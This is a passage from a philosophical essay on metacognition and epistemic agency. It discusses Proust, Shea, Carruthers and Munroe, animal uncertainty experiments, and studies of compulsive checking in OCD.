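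Freitas and Santos object that Sosa's picture of agency may be empirically implausible. Young children and some animals seem to respond to how well they are remembering or perceiving, although they can't reflect on their own minds. This is good evidence that people don't need reflection to be sensitive to their chances of being right, but it doesn't show that adults never judge in the way Sosa describes. The more serious problem is that such judgements may be rare. The contestant's doubt simply occurs to her, and if she acts on it without forming a view of her competence, she falls short of full agency on Sosa's account.

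### Proust on mental actions

Joëlle Proust makes self-assessment part of agency without requiring reflection. A mental action is something a person does in thought, such as trying to remember a name. Proust, in *Epistemic Norms and Rationality*, divides solving a problem into four steps:

1. evaluating whether the problem is worth solving
2. evaluating whether one can solve it in the circumstances
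3. monitoring how much time and effort to spend, and stopping if there is no progress
4. checking whether the result is likely to be correct.

Practical reasons drive the first and third steps. Prize money can make a question worth a longer search. But the prize doesn't affect whether the contestant has the answer in her memory or whether "Canberra" is right, so the second and fourth steps, which Proust calls self-probing and post-evaluating, are purely epistemic. According to Freitas and Santos, Proust regards such self-assessment as part of every mental action but not of ordinary bodily ones. Someone with no sense of whether a name was likely to come, or whether it had come, would not be trying to remember it.

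A reader of Proust's essay objected that he often finds his mislaid shoes while reading messages on his phone, without taking any such steps. Proust replied that his brain must still select a routine and stop the search when, and only when, it succeeds. Her reply defends the claim that evaluation takes place but weakens the claim that the person does the evaluating. At least for habitual searches, it fits the inner-cause view better than the constitutive one.

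Proust holds that the assessment usually takes the form of a feeling. In *How does metacognition work?*, she argues that the brain predicts success from how a mental process unfolds, not from what the process is about. Recordings from single neurons in rats suggest that the brain uses signs such as how soon neural activity begins and how coherent it is. Feedback then adjusts the predictions, so feelings that have misled a person should lose some of their influence.

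Proust uses a thought experiment about a "brain in the lab" to argue that such feelings are not all the guidance a thinker needs, and that having them available is not what makes her responsible for her mental actions. Suppose, to fill in the details, that experimenters have for years told a woman that she was right whenever an answer came to her slowly and wrong whenever it came quickly. Slow answers now feel certain to her and quick ones feel doubtful. She asks herself whether she can answer, searches, checks the result and acts on her feelings, just as the contestant does, and she can't tell from her experience that anything is wrong. Proust concludes that educated feelings differ from illusory ones in the past exchanges with the world that calibrated them, not in how they feel.

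The argument shows that acting on feelings is not enough to make beliefs reliable, but it doesn't clearly show that the woman lacks agency. She still tries to get things right by the only means she has, just as a carpenter with a misprinted ruler still measures the wood. Someone who monitors herself constantly can therefore have agency without having reliable beliefs.

Proust also thinks people can be mistaken about which mental action they are performing. In Solomon Asch's experiments, seven confederates gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line, and the real participant, who spoke last, went along with them in 38 per cent of cases. Asch thought most of these people knowingly conformed. Proust suggests that some believed they were reporting what they saw when they were joining a collective decision. She cites later evidence that a majority can bias perception itself. If she is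 right, asking oneself "Is that what I see?" won't always reveal the mistake, because the group has already influenced what the person sees.

### A feeling that one thought follows from another

The agency that matters most for belief may lie in inference, where Kornblith saw only a mechanism. Shea's *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions* starts with an example from Paul Boghossian. Whenever a highly strung man thinks that he is having fun, he finds himself concluding that there is a great deal of suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow from the first, the way a conclusion does in ordinary inference. Shea asks what the difference is.

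Boghossian's own answer is that the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion. If that means having a belief about support, the belief looks like a further premise, and the thinker then needs another belief about how it bears on the conclusion. It would also rule out young children, who lack the concept of support. Shea proposes instead that each inference comes with a feeling of reliability or unreliability. He illustrates it with two arguments about cards:

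- If the card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. It is green at the top. So it is red at the bottom.
- If the card is blue at the top, it is yellow at the bottom. It is not yellow at the bottom. So it is not blue at the top.

Both inferences are valid, but most people find the first smoother and feel surer of it. On Shea's account, the premises trigger a tendency to draw the conclusion and, at the same time, a feeling about that inference. The feeling then affects whether the person draws the conclusion, how confident she is of it, and whether she stops to think.

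Shea points out that Boghossian's example covers two cases. In one, the gloomy thought intrudes on the man, and he does nothing. In the other, he infers it but feels insecure about the step, which may lead him to think again. The insecure inference is an exercise of agency even though the feeling of reliability is low, so something other than that feeling must make it an action rather than a mere mental event like the intrusion. Shea leaves open what that is. He combines parts of two views, treating the feeling by itself as an inner cause but allowing that it may be one component of a larger arrangement that constitutes agency.

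The feeling also lets reflection have lasting effects. Philosophy students learn that they can't assume there is a set for every description, because the assumption leads to contradictions. They don't have time to recall the proof in every conversation, but Shea suggests that learning about the contradictions makes the inference feel less reliable, so they hesitate the next time they are about to make it, without having to remember why. This would be the kind of indirect control over future beliefs that Olson described.

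The proposal is plausible but largely untested. Experiments have measured how right a conclusion feels, which also depends on how familiar and believable the conclusion is. They have not isolated a feeling about the step itself. Shea infers that such a feeling exists from the similar feelings that accompany perception and memory. Based on those, he expects it to track reliability loosely but well enough to be useful.

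### Whether doubt is about oneself

The philosopher Peter Carruthers rejects an assumption that Sosa, Proust and Shea share, that a feeling of doubt concerns the thinker's own mind. He thinks uncertainty is an estimate of how likely something in the world is, and that the feeling of uncertainty arises when someone judges that an action is unlikely to succeed. The contestant's doubt would then be about whether saying "Sydney" will win the point. She can notice the doubt and think about it, but the doubt itself involves no thought about her own mind.

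Much of the debate concerns animals. In experiments by J. David Smith and colleagues, macaques judged whether a pattern was sparse or dense. They earned a reward if they were right and got a time-out if they were wrong, but they could also press a symbol to skip the trial. They skipped more often as the patterns became harder to tell apart. People did much the same, and said they had skipped because they felt unsure. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, monkeys could decline a memory test and receive a less attractive food instead. They were more accurate on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take, much as people are more accurate when they can withhold answers.

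Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, explain skipping as a response to risk. In their view, a monkey facing a hard pattern expects that either answer will probably lead to a time-out, so it prefers to move on. They cite evidence from capuchins, which hardly used the skip option when there were two possible answers and a guess earned a reward half the time. When there were six possible answers and a guess succeeded less than a fifth of the time, the capuchins began to skip the hard trials. This suggests that they had rarely skipped before because they were more tolerant of risk than macaques, not because they lacked an ability that macaques have.

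Carruthers and Williams also describe a study by Nicholson and colleagues, who gave people a skipping task like the monkeys' and one that asked for confidence ratings. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated. Autistic adults did as well as others at skipping but worse at rating their confidence. Carruthers and Williams infer that only the ratings require metacognition, and that people produce them by applying to themselves the ability they use to understand others. The low correlation may only reflect unstable measures, but the contrast in the autistic group is harder to dismiss. Carruthers and Williams grant that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition but see little reason to believe it.

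Proust (2019) argues that animals have a non-reflective kind. Her best evidence is that the signs of uncertainty in rats' brains come from the activity of deciding rather than from the stimulus or recent rewards. But evidence about where an estimate comes from doesn't settle what it is about. A driver can tell how steep a hill is from how hard her engine is labouring, and her estimate is still about the hill. Similarly, a monkey could use its own hesitation to estimate the chance of a time-out.

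Spatan (2024), in *Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty*, argues that estimates of likelihood can't explain people's feelings of uncertainty. On the simplest of the three versions of the idea he discusses, people feel certain when their estimate passes a fixed threshold. He gives the counterexample of two doctors, Sarah and Hannah, who both know that the chance of catching a certain disease twice is 0.001 per cent. Reinfection would be trivial for Sarah but fatal for Hannah, so Sarah feels certain that she is safe and Hannah doesn't. In another example, Clotilde feels certain that she will never sign her name exactly the same way twice, but not that she will lose a lottery with 100,000 tickets, although she knows the two are equally probable.

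On the second version, high stakes lower the estimate itself. Spatan objects that Hannah's estimate is the same as Sarah's. On the third version, high stakes raise the threshold. This explains both examples, but Spatan thinks it makes certainty depend too much on practical considerations. Suppose a millionaire offers you a million dollars to feel uncertain whether you have two hands. If stakes set the threshold, the offer should raise it and you should start to feel uncertain, but you would first have to find a real reason for doubt. Spatan proposes instead that a feeling of uncertainty responds to whether one's evidence is good enough to close the question, and that stakes can bias this response without being part of what it is about.

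The bribe example is a good objection to a threshold that moves with every incentive. The doctors example is less convincing, since one could say that Hannah is as certain as Sarah but much more afraid. Hannah's case is also a problem for Spatan's own proposal. If stakes should not affect whether to close a question, her doubt is a bias, yet it seems sensible for her to investigate further than Sarah does. Spatan limits his conclusion to people who can reflect on themselves and leaves open whether it applies to animals.

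If Carruthers is right, the contestant's doubt can still cause her to search again, and it makes her beliefs just as reliable. But acting on that doubt is then no more a self-assessment than avoiding thin ice is. The view that metacognitive control constitutes epistemic agency would therefore have to rely on the explicit self-assessment that Sosa describes. If Proust is right, monkeys perform mental actions, and anyone who thinks epistemic agency consists in acting on such feelings must accept that monkeys have some epistemic agency.

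### Sorting beliefs from imaginings

Metacognition may also explain why we have so little direct control over our beliefs. You can imagine that you are ten feet tall, but you can't make yourself believe it, even for a million dollars. Munroe (2025), in *Why Can't We Just Believe What We Want?*, points out that the same is true of memory. You can picture yourself playing billiards with David Hume in 1733, but you can't make yourself seem to remember it. Explanations that appeal to the nature of belief, such as Williams's, don't cover memory, so Munroe looks for a cause common to both.

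Remembering and imagining draw on much the same processes in the brain, and so do believing a claim and merely entertaining it. Thoughts don't come marked as one or the other, so Munroe argues that metacognitive processes have to infer which they are from cues, including how easily they come to mind. A thought that feels certain enough functions as a belief, in that it ends the search for an answer and guides action. One that feels uncertain remains an idea the person is only considering. Combining ideas that don't normally go together takes effort, and effort produces uncertainty, so the harder someone tries to believe that she is ten feet tall, the less it feels like a belief.

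A study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues provides evidence that ease has this effect. People first rated how interesting some statements were, and later rated how likely each statement on a longer list was to be true. They were more inclined to believe that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots if they had already read that statement, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked. Munroe also mentions a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs ten cents, because that answer comes quickly and feels right, but the correct answer is five cents. He adds that people make fewer such mistakes when the question is in a font that is hard to read, but Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined 17 studies in 2015 and found no effect.

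Munroe argues that people can't override their uncertainty and believe what they like, even though some do resist the ten-cent answer. Munroe's reason is that they can override a feeling only with other thoughts, such as "I do in fact believe this", and those thoughts need a feeling of certainty too. So does any further thought they add in support. At every level, a process they don't directly control determines whether the thought counts as a belief.

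The ease with which a thought comes to mind can't fully explain why we believe it. Sherlock Holmes's address comes to mind easily, but nobody who knows the stories concludes that he lived there, and people believe the conclusion of a long proof even though following it is hard work. Munroe allows for other cues and says that their exact combination doesn't matter. But to explain why we can't believe at will, he has to show that we can't produce these other cues at will either, and he says much less about them.

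If he is broadly right, anyone who both believes and imagines needs one kind of metacognition. Even Rosa must have it, since she can tell her opinions from her daydreams. This doesn't support the constitutive view, because the sorting is automatic and limits what she can do. It is the clearest example of monitoring that fits the inner-cause view.

### Compulsive checking

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may go back ten times to make sure the stove is off, while recognising that this is excessive. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) tested whether people with OCD act in ways that don't match their confidence, using a task that did not involve checking. Twenty-four patients and 25 other people placed a bucket on a ring to catch particles flying out from the centre, and rated their confidence before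 each one. The particles landed around one spot, with some scatter, and the spot moved once every eight trials on average.

A good player makes a large adjustment only when she has reason to think the spot has moved, because most misses are due to scatter. The researchers measured adjustments as

learning rate = distance the bucket moves / distance of the last miss

On average, the patients with OCD moved the bucket by 52% of the distance they had missed by, and the people without OCD by 31%. Yet the patients' confidence rose and fell just as the others' did, dropping when the spot moved and recovering as evidence built up. They seemed to know when the spot was stable, but kept moving the bucket towards the latest particle. Changes in their confidence were less closely related to changes in the bucket's position (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.12 for the others), and the relation was weakest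 in the patients with the most severe symptoms.

The patients' confidence was accurate but had little connection with what they did. That fits the by-product view, but it also fits the view that confidence normally guides action, since the link between them may have been broken in these patients. The patients also played worse than the others, as one would expect if confidence normally helps to control the bucket. This isn't proof, because a single estimate of where the particles will land could guide both confidence and action, and in the patients it might have guided only confidence.

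Later results are mixed. In *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, 437 people did the same task online, and those with more compulsive symptoms again showed a weaker link between confidence and action. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, expected to find the same weaker link when they gave 600 people the reminder task with coloured circles, but more compulsive people used their confidence as much as anyone else. They set fewer reminders, partly because they were overconfident. Boldt and colleagues warn that compulsive traits in the general population differ from OCD, in which people are usually underconfident.

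Underconfidence may also explain checking. In *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, patients could check before making a perceptual decision. They checked more than other people, especially if they had little confidence, but those who checked more were not significantly more accurate. *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* found that patients were less confident overall but adjusted their confidence to new evidence better than other people did. Vaghi and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they standardised each person's ratings and so compared only how the ratings rose and fell. Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner (2024), in *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, show with a computer model that compulsions can arise from a single disturbance, a lack of confidence that one's precautions work.

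Some people who check repeatedly may therefore be like Marta, who is sure that her stove is off but goes back anyway, while others may be like Nina, who goes back because she never feels sure, however often she looks.

Marta's case counts against a simple constitutive view of belief. Her confidence no longer guides her actions, but her belief that the stove is off still responds to the evidence, and she can say why she holds it. On Hieronymi's account, she is as answerable for it as anyone would be. But she has lost control over her inquiry, because she can't stop investigating a question she has already settled.

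Nina, by contrast, acts on her doubt every time, so if epistemic agency were just acting on one's confidence, she would be exercising a great deal of it. But she regards the checking as excessive and can't stop, so it is more natural to say that her doubt compels her to check. The checking may also make the doubt worse. In 2003 Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had healthy people repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. Afterwards, the participants trusted their memory of the last check less, although it was about as accurate as before. Sosa could reply that Nina believes on reflection that she has checked enough, but that this belief doesn't guide her. On his account, her checking would fall short of full agency for the same reason as Marta's. However, this reply abandons the idea that agency consists in acting on feelings of doubt.

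### Discounting a feeling

Shea describes a student who learns that, in multiple-choice tests, the answer that comes most easily is often a trap. On the bat-and-ball problem, she still feels drawn to ten cents, but she distrusts the feeling and takes time to think. Nina also knows that her feeling is misleading, but only the student's opinion of her feeling affects what she does next.

On the by-product view, the student would have nothing to resist, because the feeling would not be pushing her towards an answer. The inner-cause view explains the push, but it doesn't easily explain why she can resist the pull towards ten cents when a classmate who feels the same pull gives in. To explain that, we have to mention what she thinks of her own first impressions. In a related argument, *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026) claims that control driven by feelings alone is not a robust case of explicit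 metacognitive control, and that people's beliefs about their own minds influence which cues they follow. Someone who trusts her intuition, for example, may discount good evidence against it.

The student therefore supports a modified constitutive view, on which agency consists in directing one's inquiry according to an assessment of one's own thinking, including how far to trust one's feelings. Nina makes this assessment but can't use it to direct her checking. The woman in the laboratory can direct her thinking but has had no chance to discover that her feelings mislead her.

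Munroe's argument seems to apply here too, because the student's distrust guides her only if it feels right to her, and she doesn't choose that feeling. But any series of checks has to end with a step the person hasn't checked, and Sosa and Shea require only that that step be reliable. Similarly, in bodily action, a member who raises her hand to vote is the one voting even though she doesn't supervise the nerve signals that lift her hand.

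The modified view covers what the student looks into and when she stops, but not the moment when she works out that the ball costs five cents and is convinced. She doesn't decide to be convinced, and monitoring how well she is thinking won't make that step her own. If it is her own, it is because she has settled the question for reasons she can give, as Hieronymi says, or because she would have answered differently had the reasons been different, as McHugh says. Rosa could meet both conditions without ever having doubted an answer.
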